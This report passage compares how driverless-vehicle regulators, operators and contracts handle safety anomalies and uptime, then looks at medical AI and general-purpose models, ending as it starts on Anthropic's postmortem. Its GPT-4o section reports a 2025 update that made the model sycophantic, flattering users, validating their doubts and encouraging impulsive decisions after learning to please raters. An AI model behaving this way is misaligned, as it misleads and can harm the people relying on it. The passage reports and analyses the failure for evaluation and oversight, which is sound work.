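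UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The formal notice gives countries six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), Connected Automated Driving had expected it to apply within about a month.

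The regulation requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The maker has to support this with a safety case, a safety management system, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. After approval, it must keep monitoring its vehicles, report safety-relevant events to the authority, and fit equipment that stores data about those events. If vehicles on the road fail more often than the safety case predicted, the authority has grounds to reopen the approval.

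The UN rules rely on these duties more than on tests with a pass mark. This suits software that changes every few weeks, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree, and since countries recognise one another's approvals, a company could apply to the more lenient one. Shared guidance would help, but it was still a draft in mid-2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of a framework and warns against treating them as final proof that the technology is safe (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

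The EU already has working rules for type approval of the automated driving system (ADS) in fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The current amended version dates from March 2026. Approval combines an assessment of the vehicle with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and in-service reports. The original version applied only to small series, which for cars means 1,500 vehicles of a type per year, a limit that works like a legally required staged rollout.

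Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard: a careful and competent human driver. It makes an authorised company responsible for how the vehicle drives. It also provides for inspectors who, like air accident investigators, examine incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. Under the Act, it is a crime to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information. In the Cruise case, where officials received an incomplete account of a crash, such a law would have put individual managers at risk of prosecution as well as the company.

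Secondary rules will set most of the British detail, including which events companies must report and how soon. The government called for evidence on many of these points in December 2025 and aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services earlier. Until those rules are in place, the Act's powers over fully authorised vehicles have little practical effect.

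China focuses on software updates. Since 2021, carmakers have needed approval before they add or change automated driving functions over the air. In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator tightened the rules on testing and registering updates and told carmakers not to use updates to hide defects. A mandatory standard for updates, similar in purpose to UN Regulation No. 156, began to apply to new vehicle types in January 2026. China told the UN forum that its coming national rules for ADS build on the UN draft and add more detailed requirements.

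Requiring approval before release could catch a regression such as Waymo's school-bus fault, but only if the authority ran the right test, which Waymo's own engineers had not done. It would also delay repairs. Waymo's hotfix took 18 days to reach every car, and a two-week review beforehand would have nearly doubled that. An approval system like China's needs a fast route for urgent repairs, with a fuller review afterwards.

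### Safety cases and performance indicators

The UN rules and California's are both based on the safety case. California requires an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", with evidence on everything from component faults to remote assistance. For example, the company must state the average and maximum latency between the car and the remote agent. It must also describe how it investigates incidents. California requires test driving too, usually 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles. But 50,000 miles without a failure only rules out failures more common than about one in 17,000 miles, so regulators have to rely mainly on the safety case.

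UL 4600 is the best-known standard for the safety case of an autonomous product. The safety organisation UL first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman helped to write it. It lists the topics that a safety case should cover and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark and does not prescribe particular tests. It is voluntary in the United States.

A safety case is a prediction, and UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to check whether it still holds. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. An ordinary business figure, such as crashes per quarter, isn't tied to any particular claim.

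Suppose a safety case claims that the car wrongly passes a stopped school bus in fewer than 1 in 20,000 encounters, and the fleet has 4,000 encounters a week. At exactly that rate, the company should expect one failure every five weeks, and would see two or more in a given week less than 2% of the time. Two failures in a week would therefore be good evidence that the claim is false. The company would have to restrict the cars, repair the fault or change the claim, and explain its choice to the regulator.

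Some indicators can give a warning before anything goes wrong. One could track the distance at which the car first detects a school bus's stop arm. Another could test an assumption, such as that remote agents answer 99% of requests within a minute. During the San Francisco power cut, that second indicator would have crossed its threshold well before Waymo suspended service. A regulator who had agreed on the threshold in advance would not have had to argue about what counted as too slow.

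Companies choose their own claims and thresholds, so a company can set a threshold so loose that it never crosses it. A hazard that nobody thought of also has no indicator. Regulators can address loose thresholds by reviewing them before deployment and asking for the reasoning behind each one. To find the missing hazards, they need sources that do not depend on the safety case, such as police notices, complaints and crash reports. When these reveal an event that no indicator covers, the company should add an indicator for it.

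### Auditing a company's safety management

Safety management auditors examine the people and procedures behind the cars. California asks companies to describe their safety management systems under four headings (policy, promotion, risk management and assurance) and to give examples of incidents those systems detected and how they handled each one. The UN rules go further by requiring an audit.

A useful audit starts with 20 incidents picked at random from the logs. The auditor follows each one from the first report to the final decision to find out who saw it, how long it waited, who could have restricted the fleet, and why they did or didn't. At Waymo, an auditor could ask about the car that got stuck in high water in San Antonio on 4 April 2026. If the company had good reasons for not restricting the fleet, it should have a record of them. If nobody had connected the incident with the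 risk of flooding, the process is at fault, and the same fault will affect how the company handles other hazards.

Choosing the examples at random is important because a company that picks its own will pick the ones it handled well. An auditor whom the company pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient, so it is safer for the regulator to choose the auditor. Even a strict audit can't show that the cars are safe, since a company can follow every procedure and still make a bad decision. An audit is most useful for judging how far to trust the company's other evidence.

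### Trade secrets and public scrutiny

Under the federal crash order, companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the narrative of the crash. Everything else except personal details is public. Outsiders need these three items most when looking for a pattern. Without them, a researcher can count crashes but cannot tell whether they followed an update or had the same cause.

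Companies have a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed narrative can show competitors how their software makes decisions. NHTSA sees the full text, but it says that federal law stops it from sharing confidential parts with anyone else, including state governments. California avoids this problem by requiring companies to submit the full report directly to the state. The public still sees only the redacted version, and several organisations, including Consumer Reports (2026), raised concerns about the published data in comments to NHTSA.

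NHTSA should publish whether the car was inside its ODD, because the ODD is a public promise and the answer reveals almost nothing about the code. It could also identify the software version by a label such as "release 14" instead of its trade name, so that researchers could group crashes by release. Narratives are harder to publish, but a short description of the cars' movements that leaves out the software's reasoning would usually be enough. The companies refused to tell Markey (2026) how often remote staff help their cars, but that is a different issue, because no regulator routinely collects that figure either.

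### Crashes and near misses

Some commenters on the federal order wanted companies to report near misses, but NHTSA refused because of the extra work. Everyone can recognise a crash, whereas companies could define a near miss in ways that suit them. A company with good monitoring would also find more near misses than a careless one, and so look worse.

California's experience supports this worry. For years it required companies to report every "disengagement" during testing, when the ADS switched off or the test driver took over. A cautious company that told its drivers to take over early would have a worse figure than a reckless one. The California DMV stopped requiring these reports in April. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, stakeholders had argued for reporting system failures instead, to avoid large numbers of reports about routine deactivations.

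The state now also collects reports of hard braking by test vehicles on roads with limits of at least 35 mph (56 km/h). An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s (11 km/h). Companies cannot easily manipulate this definition, and they must name the type of object that triggered the braking, which helps to distinguish braking for a child from braking for a plastic bag. But the requirement ends when a company moves from testing to deployment, so the DMV stops receiving data on needless braking just as the fleet grows. The federal order also leaves out many of the minor collisions that such braking causes.

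A better addition to crash reports would be a short list of serious failures that are as easy to recognise as a crash: passing a school bus with its stop arm out, entering a closed lane, driving into deep water, or ignoring a police officer's signal. Most of the recalls Waymo filed between December 2025 and November 2026 were for these failures. Police, road crews and bus cameras can often confirm them, so a company that failed to report one would risk being caught.

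### The burden on small operators

NHTSA estimates that complying with the crash order takes companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version. It assumes each report takes two hours. Companies with no crashes no longer have to file, so large fleets do most of the work. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the US market, still wanted five business days instead of five calendar days to report serious crashes. NHTSA refused because companies can add details later.

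The estimate is probably too high for driverless vehicles. NHTSA allows for 5,425 ADS crashes a year, while the California Assembly's briefing counts 927 in the twelve months before June 2026, though fleets are growing quickly. Reporting mileage would also add little work. If each of the 67 ADS companies that NHTSA expects spent two hours a month on it, the total would rise by 1,608 hours, or about 8%. Companies that operate in California already have to compile their mileage there.

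Safety cases and audits burden small companies more because much of the work is the same for a fleet of any size. If a safety case took 4,000 hours, that would be less than an hour per vehicle for Waymo's fleet of 4,488, but 400 hours per vehicle for a company with ten shuttles. Exempting small companies would be a mistake, since a faulty car is equally dangerous to a pedestrian whatever the size of its fleet, and small fleets can have faults too, as Pony.ai's recall of three cars shows. Matching the requirements to the danger makes more sense. California does this in part by requiring 10,000 test miles for vehicles that cannot exceed 25 mph (40 km/h), and 500,000 in each phase for heavy trucks.

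### Do frequent recalls mean the system works?

Waymo filed five software recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. Its defenders can argue that the recall system is working as it should, because the company finds a fault, repairs every car within weeks and discloses the fault publicly. By contrast, owners of ordinary cars often ignore recall notices for years. As the fleet grows, it also encounters rare situations sooner, so recalls would become more frequent even if each car drove as well as before.

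Critics can answer that a recall shows the fault got past every test, and that easy repairs tempt a company to release software too early. The number of recalls cannot settle this, because it depends partly on how readily a company calls a fault a safety defect. A company that quietly repaired the same faults in routine releases would have fewer recalls but deserve less trust.

Regulators can learn more from other facts, such as who noticed the fault first, how quickly the company restricted its cars, and above all whether the same failure came back. Waymo's later recalls show no repeat of the towed-pickup or utility-pole collisions, but its cars did pass school buses, enter flooded streets and drive into closed lanes again after the company had tried to prevent each problem. A regulator should worry more about a company with three recalls for the same fault than about one with eight recalls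 for eight different faults. To tell the two apart, it needs recall reports that include failure rates after the repair, which Part 573 does not require.

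## What do customers and partners need to know about uptime and incidents?

A driverless service can satisfy its regulators and still be unreliable. A truck that parks whenever it rains may be safe, but a company shipping fresh fruit needs to know how often that will happen. Riders, ride-hailing platforms, cities and insurers also depend on the service, and they need different facts.

| Customer or partner | Before relying on the service | After an incident |
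|---|---|---|
| Rider | Whether a car will come and can make the whole trip | When help will arrive, and whether it is safe to get out |
| Ride-hailing platform | How many cars will be available in each area and hour | Immediate notice of a pause, and facts to give passengers |
| Freight company | The share of promised hours a truck can run, by route and weather | When the load will move, and whether other trucks have the same fault |
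| City | How many cars could block streets at once, and whom to call | Where the cars are, and when the road will be clear |
| Insurer | Miles driven on each type of road with each software version | Who or what was in control, and how many vehicles share the fault |

### Calculating availability

Engineers usually measure uptime as availability:

$$A = \frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

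MTBF is the mean time between failures, counted in hours of service, and MTTR is the mean time to recover. If a car gets stranded once every 500 service hours and recovery takes 45 minutes, its availability is 500 / 500.75, or 99.85%. If bad weather also closes the service for 3% of the promised hours, availability falls to 0.97 × 99.85%, or 96.9%. In 1,000 promised hours, the car is unavailable for 30 hours because of weather and only about 1.5 hours because of strandings, so the operator would gain far more uptime by making its cars able to drive in rain than by preventing breakdowns.

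Halving the recovery time improves availability exactly as much as doubling the time between failures, but the effects on a city differ. The first change leaves the same number of blocked lanes for half as long, while the second halves the number. Customers should therefore ask for both times as well as the availability percentage.

With 20-minute trips, one stranding per 500 hours is one per 1,500 trips. A commuter who takes 500 trips a year would be stranded about once every three years, which many people would accept. But a fleet of 1,000 cars in service for 20 hours a day would have 40 strandings a day, and the city would have to deal with all of them.

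Availability also doesn't show whether failures happen together. A fleet would have the same 99.85% availability if every car stopped at once for 65 minutes a month and none failed at any other time. A platform can replace one stranded car with another, but it can't replace a whole fleet, and the San Francisco power cut showed that simultaneous stops can overwhelm remote staff. A contract should therefore limit how many vehicles may be out of service at the same time, in addition to setting an availability target.

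### What exactly did the operator promise?

When Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways in November 2026, they could still drive on other roads. A car like that counts as running, although many trips become slower or impossible. Suppose 30% of the trips that riders request would normally use a freeway. Without freeways, two-thirds of those trips take longer and the other third are impossible. With the same strandings and weather closures as before, and requests spread evenly over the day, the operator could report any of these figures:

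| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Running time as a share of hours when the weather allows service | 99.85% |
| Running time as a share of all promised hours | 96.9% |
| Requested trips that the cars can make | 87.2% |
| Requested trips that the cars can make in the usual time | 67.8% |

All four are correct, but a platform that earns money from completed trips needs the third and fourth, which an operator has the least reason to advertise. The contract should specify the hours, roads, weather and journey times the operator promises to cover. It should also say whether that promise shrinks if the operator narrows its operational design domain (ODD), since an operator could otherwise raise its availability by promising less.

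### What driverless trucking companies publish

A company's on-time record depends on which deliveries it promised. In its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora claims "100% on-time performance" for its customers, but says bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025. Both can be true if Aurora has people drive some loads, or if it schedules driverless loads around the weather, since loads it never accepts don't count as late. If the constraint always meant no driverless service, a customer who wanted that service around the clock would have had it only about 60% of the time.

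Aurora's trucks can now drive without a human in rain, fog and heavy wind, which Aurora advertises under the heading "More Uptime". Aurora describes a large potential gain in uptime, not a measured one. Customers and partners can ask for the share of time that weather constrained the trucks in 2026, counted the same way as the 40%.

Utilisation is the amount of work a truck does, which is different from how long it is available. According to MarketBeat's *Aurora Innovation Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, Aurora's chief executive said that driverless trucks working for the carrier Werner averaged over 4,000 miles a week. At 60 mph (97 km/h), that is about 67 hours of driving, or 40% of the week. The trucks may have been available for much longer, since they also spend time loading, refuelling and waiting for freight.

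Customers who run a truck for more hours a day have less time to catch up after an outage. Aurora plans to haul sand for Detmar Logistics for over 20 hours a day, which leaves under four hours for maintenance and updates. A six-hour outage would take at least a day and a half to make up, even if the truck needed no maintenance. A truck on Werner's schedule could probably catch up within a day.

Kodiak AI, which installs its driving system in customers' own trucks, also publishes operating totals. Kodiak AI (2026) reports over 40,000 hours of paid driverless operation by the end of June, when its customers had 35 driverless trucks. Readers can't calculate availability from that total without knowing how many hours Kodiak had promised. In Benzinga's *Kodiak AI Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Kodiak's chief executive puts the company's "autonomy readiness measure" at 99%. He gives this figure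 as a sign of progress towards launching long-haul trucks with nobody in the cab, not as a measure of uptime.

Availability will matter more as customers buy the trucks themselves, because an owner has to pay for a truck whether or not its driving system works. While Aurora hauls the freight, an idle truck is mainly Aurora's loss, and the customer can judge the service by whether loads arrive on time. Aurora expects to start moving to customer-owned trucks in 2027 under a model called Driver as a Service, and Kodiak has a similar agreement with DTL Transport for 75 trucks.

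A customer can also be left without backup drivers. According to Aurora, Value Truck, a carrier that will use Aurora's system on two long routes, plans to have its own drivers concentrate on local freight. If a fault then takes the driverless trucks out of service, those drivers will be busy elsewhere. Value Truck therefore needs to know how long a fleetwide suspension could last, as well as how often a single truck fails.

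OOIDA, an American truckers' association whose members compete with driverless trucks, complained in 2025 that mostly voluntary federal reporting leaves the public "in the dark" about safety and reliability (Land Line, *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas*, 2025). The complaint is overstated about crashes, which companies must report, but fair about reliability.

### Robotaxi platforms, riders and cities

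Uber expects to have about 700 fully driverless vehicles on its platform by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 in 2027, according to Observer's *Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi Ramps Up Robotaxi Deals as Freight Revenue Jumps* (2026). These figures don't measure how many hours the vehicles can take passengers. Uber's investments in its partners depend on deployment milestones. If a milestone counts only the vehicles a partner puts on the road, it gives the partner no reason to keep them available.

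Uber can send a human driver when a robotaxi fails, but it needs warning to replace robotaxis across a whole city. If 150 robotaxis each carry two parties an hour, a sudden pause sends 300 extra requests an hour to human drivers. With half an hour's notice, Uber could offer higher pay to get more drivers on the road.

A platform can also cause downtime. Lyft agreed in 2025 to maintain Waymo's cars in Nashville through a subsidiary, so either company could be at fault when a car there is out of service. The two companies would need a shared record of when each car was in the depot and why.

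Public data on robotaxis mostly measure activity. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. That count leaves out people who requested a car and could not get one. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, so a reliability figure based on rides would also miss many of the failures that matter to a city, such as an empty car blocking a fire station.

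Riders often learn of a pause from the app or the news. A public status page listing the closed areas and roads, when each closure began and when to expect the next update would serve them better. Anyone could then add up the closures and check an operator's claims. Status messages also have to be realistic, unlike the promise of prompt help that one stranded passenger saw in Wuhan.

Cities need a company phone line that is answered promptly. Kodiak AI's plan for emergency crews, published on a Texas state website, gives a toll-free line to its command centre and describes the trucks' ODD. But San Francisco had a hotline for Waymo too, and calls were answered far too slowly during the power cut. A useful promise would state how quickly the company will answer when many vehicles fail at once.

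### Inside a driverless trucking contract

Kodiak Robotics' *Master Services Agreement* gives much more detail. It is a July 2024 contract with Fountainhead Logistics, which uses Kodiak's system to haul sand for the oil industry. Kodiak, now called Kodiak AI, filed a public copy but blacked out nearly all the numbers, including the uptime threshold, the deadlines and the size of the penalties.

Kodiak monitors the trucks from an operations centre. If a truck can no longer drive itself, Kodiak has to notify the customer within a set time and then say whether its technology was the cause. Only interruptions caused by its technology count as downtime. Kodiak is therefore the first to judge whether it is liable, although either side may audit the figures.

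The customer gets a fixed credit each time Kodiak fails to respond as agreed, and a further credit if monthly uptime falls below the threshold. Total credits cannot exceed a set share of the month's fees. If Kodiak misses the agreed service levels in enough months and doesn't correct the problem, the customer can end the contract, which is probably a more serious threat to Kodiak than the credits.

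Kodiak must also promptly tell its customer, Fountainhead, about any condition in its technology that is reasonably likely to cause a material safety problem. This should include faults that Kodiak finds in another fleet, because the clause is not limited to events on Fountainhead's own trucks. Fountainhead needs that information because the contract makes it completely responsible for operating the trucks under transport regulations.

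After an interruption, Kodiak must deliver a final report by the later of two deadlines, one of which starts only when it has installed a permanent solution, so a year-long repair can delay the report by a year. Waymo's repair for chains and gates took about two years from the first collision. A customer facing a wait that long would need an interim report well before the repair was finished.

### What insurers need

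Kodiak's contract requires Kodiak and the customer to carry insurance, and each pays for harm to outsiders in proportion to its fault. To divide a claim, their insurers need to know what the truck detected, which software it was running, whether a person was driving and who last worked on the truck. If a loose sensor contributes to a crash, for example, the cause might be Kodiak's installation or the customer's maintenance, because the customer takes over most inspection and upkeep once its staff are certified.

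Insurers also need to know how many vehicles could fail for the same reason. If 1,000 trucks produce an average of 10 unrelated claims a year, the chance of more than 20 in a year is below 0.2%. Suppose instead that ordinary accidents cause only five claims a year, but there is also a 5% chance each year that a faulty release causes 100 more. The average is still 10, but about one year in 20 would have around 105 claims. An insurer that looked only at the average would charge the same premium in both cases and keep far too little money in reserve for the second.

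An insurer cannot use past claims to detect a fault in next month's software, so it should ask how quickly each release reaches the fleet, what would halt the rollout, and how soon the operator could restrict every vehicle. It also needs notice when the operational design domain (ODD) changes, since a premium based on city streets may be wrong for freeways.

### When penalties discourage safe stops

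A cautious monitor stops a vehicle more often, which lowers availability. If a contract charges the operator for every stop, the operator can save money by making the monitor less sensitive. The earlier rule for responding to an alarm compared its probability of being real, $p$, with the harm from a needless stop, $C_f$, and from a missed hazard, $C_m$. If the operator also weighs a penalty $P$ for any stop, it will stop only when

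$$p > \frac{C_f + P}{C_f + C_m}$$

With $C_f = 1$ and $C_m = 1{,}000$, as before, a penalty of 9 units raises the threshold for stopping from 0.1% to 1%. If an alarm has a 0.5% chance of being real, driving on causes an expected 5 units of harm and stopping causes about 1, but the contract penalty makes driving on cheaper for the operator.

Operators also have strong reasons to avoid crashes, as the end of Cruise showed, and a capped penalty for low uptime may not change their behavior much. But serious crashes are rare, while an uptime penalty can appear on every monthly bill. Kodiak's redactions make it impossible to judge how much pressure such penalties put on Kodiak.

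If every stop were exempt, however, an operator could call each breakdown a safety stop and would have no financial reason to repair a monitor that reacts to plastic bags.

### Better contract terms

Kodiak's contract deals with part of this problem by letting the company suspend the trucks if it reasonably believes that using them is likely to cause a material safety problem. Kodiak is not liable for the customer's losses from a suspension as long as it gives prompt notice, in advance where practicable, and works to restore the service. These terms protect Kodiak when it decides to ground trucks. It is less clear how the contract treats a stop when a truck's own monitor makes it pull over, because the list of circumstances that don't count against uptime is redacted.

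A better contract would exempt both kinds of safety stop from penalties but still count them in a second, public availability figure. The two companies should agree in advance on what qualifies, and an auditor should check a random sample of recordings. If needless stops exceed an agreed rate, the operator should have to investigate and repair the monitor, and should face a penalty only if it doesn't. The operator's safety team should decide on changes to the monitor's sensitivity, without needing approval from anyone whose bonus depends on uptime.

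The contract can also penalize slow recovery instead of the stop itself. If penalties begin only after an hour, the operator has a reason to send help quickly but none to keep a possibly faulty truck moving. Another useful term in Kodiak's contract stops the downtime count while an agreed substitute is operating. The substitute is not named in the public copy, but a spare truck or a human driver would let the freight move while engineers examine the stopped vehicle.

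How quickly an operator notifies a customer should depend on what the customer can do with the information. A platform or a city needs to hear within minutes that cars have stopped. A freight company could receive a first account within a day, marked as provisional, and an interim report on the cause within two weeks, even if the repair is not ready. The operator should correct the first account as soon as it learns more, because the customer may already have passed that account on to its clients or insurer.

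The report on the cause should identify the affected software and vehicles, explain how the fault led to the event, and say whether it could happen on the customer's routes. It should also describe any restriction in force and the tests that the repair passed. A later update should give the number of times vehicles have met the same situation since the repair and how often they failed. The operator can leave out its code, but the contract should let the customer show the report to its insurer. Every customer running the same software should receive the report, even if its trucks have not yet had the problem.

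## How do medical AI and AI models in general use handle the same problem?

A hospital that buys a tool for reading scans wants much the same facts as a freight company, but it may wait months to find out whether the tool was right. For most conversations, a company that runs a chatbot never finds out whether the chatbot was right. The table compares how the three sectors handle anomalies.

| | Self-driving vehicles | Medical AI | General-purpose models |
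|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Onboard monitors, fleet data, outside reports | Checks on inputs and outputs, review by doctors, patients' later outcomes | Test questions, user feedback, automated searches of logs |
| When the truth is known | Usually within seconds | Days to years later | At once for code that won't run, often never for advice |
| Fallback | Stop, pull over, ask remote staff | A clinician decides without the tool | An older version, new instructions, a blocked action |
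| Release of changes | In stages over days or weeks | After a new review, or under a plan approved in advance | In stages, sometimes within two days |
| Who must be told | Regulators, about crashes and defects | Regulators, about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | In the EU, the AI Office, about serious incidents with the most capable models |

### Drift in patients and equipment

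A medical model can get worse without anyone changing it if the data it receives, or what those data mean, change after release. This change is called drift. For example, a hospital may start to admit older patients, or buy a scanner that produces sharper images than those in the training set. A new treatment can also make a once alarming blood result harmless, so the same input now calls for a different answer.

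When a disease becomes less common, a tool's alerts can become less reliable even if it is still just as accurate on sick patients and on healthy ones. Suppose a tool detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. If 10% of patients have the disease, 47% of its alerts are correct. If the share of patients with the disease falls to 2%, only 14% of its alerts are correct.

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 paper in JAMA Network Open, Andrew Wong and colleagues counted its alerts at 24 US hospitals in the three weeks before and the three weeks after their first COVID-19 cases. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University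 of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off.

The increase in alerts does not prove that the model had become less accurate, since the remaining patients were probably sicker. But nurses received more than twice as many alerts per patient, at a time when fever and fast breathing often meant COVID-19. The model had been weak before the pandemic too. In a separate study of Michigan patients from 2018 and 2019, Wong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all patients. A hospital that watched only for changes would have taken this poor performance as its baseline.

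### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

When a self-driving car misjudges a gap, the mistake is apparent almost at once. But if a screening tool misses a breast cancer, the woman may have no symptoms for a year or two, and the hospital that eventually diagnoses her may not be the one that used the tool.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI tool to screen 1,000 women a week, six of whom have cancer, and a new scanner raises the tool's miss rate from 10% to 20%. The tool then misses about 31 more cancers a year, but the clinic learns of hardly any of them in the first months. The tool may also start flagging 130 scans a week instead of 100. Chance alone would usually move that count by about 10, so the clinic could notice the jump within a week or two.

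The number of flags is only a proxy for the tool's accuracy, however. It can rise because more patients are ill, and it can stay the same while the tool flags the wrong people. To check for missed cancers, the clinic could have a radiologist reread a random sample of the scans that the tool did not flag. But cancer is so rare among those scans that a radiologist rereading 50 a week would find one only about once every 15 weeks. It is more efficient to reread the scans that the tool nearly flagged and, for the first few weeks, every scan from a new machine.

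In medicine, treatment can make a useful alert look like a false alarm, a problem with no close equivalent in driving. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient stays well, the records show an alert but no sepsis. The more often alerts prevent sepsis, the less accurate the model appears. Retraining the model on those records may teach it that similar patients are safe. Developers need to record what the doctor did after each alert and evaluate treated and untreated patients separately.

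### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI tools as devices. Normally a maker needs a new authorisation before it releases a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule works better for a hip implant, whose design rarely changes, than for a model that needs retraining for every new scanner. In December 2022 Congress explicitly authorised the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes future changes as part of its original application. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker can release any change that stays within it without applying again.

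In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks makers for a three-part plan for changing a device. The first part lists the specific modifications the maker intends. The second is a protocol for each modification, covering data, retraining, tests with their pass marks, and how users will receive and hear about the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. The device has to keep its intended use, and a version that fails the tests cannot be released under the plan.

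A hypothetical plan for a tool that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays could let the maker retrain it for new scanners, as long as the retrained tool still detects more than 90% of cases. If it detects 94% in the test, the maker needs about 140 confirmed cases for the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval to reach 90%. If one X-ray in 50 shows a collapsed lung, the maker has to collect about 7,000 images from the new scanner. The 90% requirement protects patients but can hold back an update that a small hospital needs.

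A plan of this kind covers changes to the model, but drift can lower a tool's performance for years while the tool stays exactly as the FDA approved it, so the plan may never apply. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, generally within 30 days, but a gradual rise in missed cases seldom shows up as a single reportable event. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, which suggests that it also saw this gap.

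### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying a different approach, in which human review decreases as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its app issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor writing them. Patients scan their faces and fill in a medical history, and the app can choose from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The app accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the exclusions. These limits serve the same purpose as an ODD. If the app's confidence is too low, it refers the patient to a physician.

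Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the app prescribes and physicians review its decisions afterwards. From then on they check only a sample. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes that sample as weekly, while HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

The difference affects how long a fault can last. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 200 is wrong. A 10% sample would include a wrong prescription about once every two months, by which time about ten patients would have received one. Monthly checks could delay its discovery by up to four more weeks, and weekly checks by up to one.

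In the early stages, 100 patients without a serious error would show only that the error rate is probably below 3%, and 500 would lower that limit to 0.6%. That test is reasonable for acne creams, because their usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be far too weak for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000. Nolla also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to its chief medical adviser in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

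The pilot has better reporting than most medical software. Nolla must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours and report how often physicians agree with the app. Nolla also sends monthly reports and checks in with patients every week, so it should hear about irritated skin quickly.

Agreement between doctors and software is easy to overrate. Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. In the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The figure rises to 97% if approval by either of two physicians is enough to count a renewal as appropriate. A safety check would normally count cases where either one objected. The physicians also relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could not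 notice a symptom it had failed to ask about.

Commenting on the Doctronic pilot in TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. One safeguard is a predetermined change control plan, which lists the permitted changes. In its approvals for two newer pilots, Utah uses another safeguard by requiring the regulator's written consent before the company reduces human oversight.

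### The GPT-4o update

General-purpose models change far more often than medical devices, and their makers usually don't need permission to update them. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and every user had it by the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

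According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night, to contain it, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Both steps were much quicker than anything in Waymo's recalls. But OpenAI had also released the update too quickly. A staged release can limit harm only if the stages last longer than the problem takes to appear, and this one was complete two days before OpenAI recognised the fault.

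The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The tests before release missed the model's sycophancy for several reasons. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small group of users also went well, but it relied partly on the same ratings that had helped to train the model, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please its raters. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

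The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval. A company that halted every release because someone felt uneasy would release very little, but OpenAI could have measured the problem they suspected within days, for example by giving both versions the same bad plan and counting how often each endorsed it. The company has since added sycophancy tests and promised to let behavioural problems block a release even if the user trials look good. It also planned an optional early phase for users who want to give feedback.

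### Three faults at once

In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic describes three faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers in August and early September 2025. All three were in the systems that run the models.

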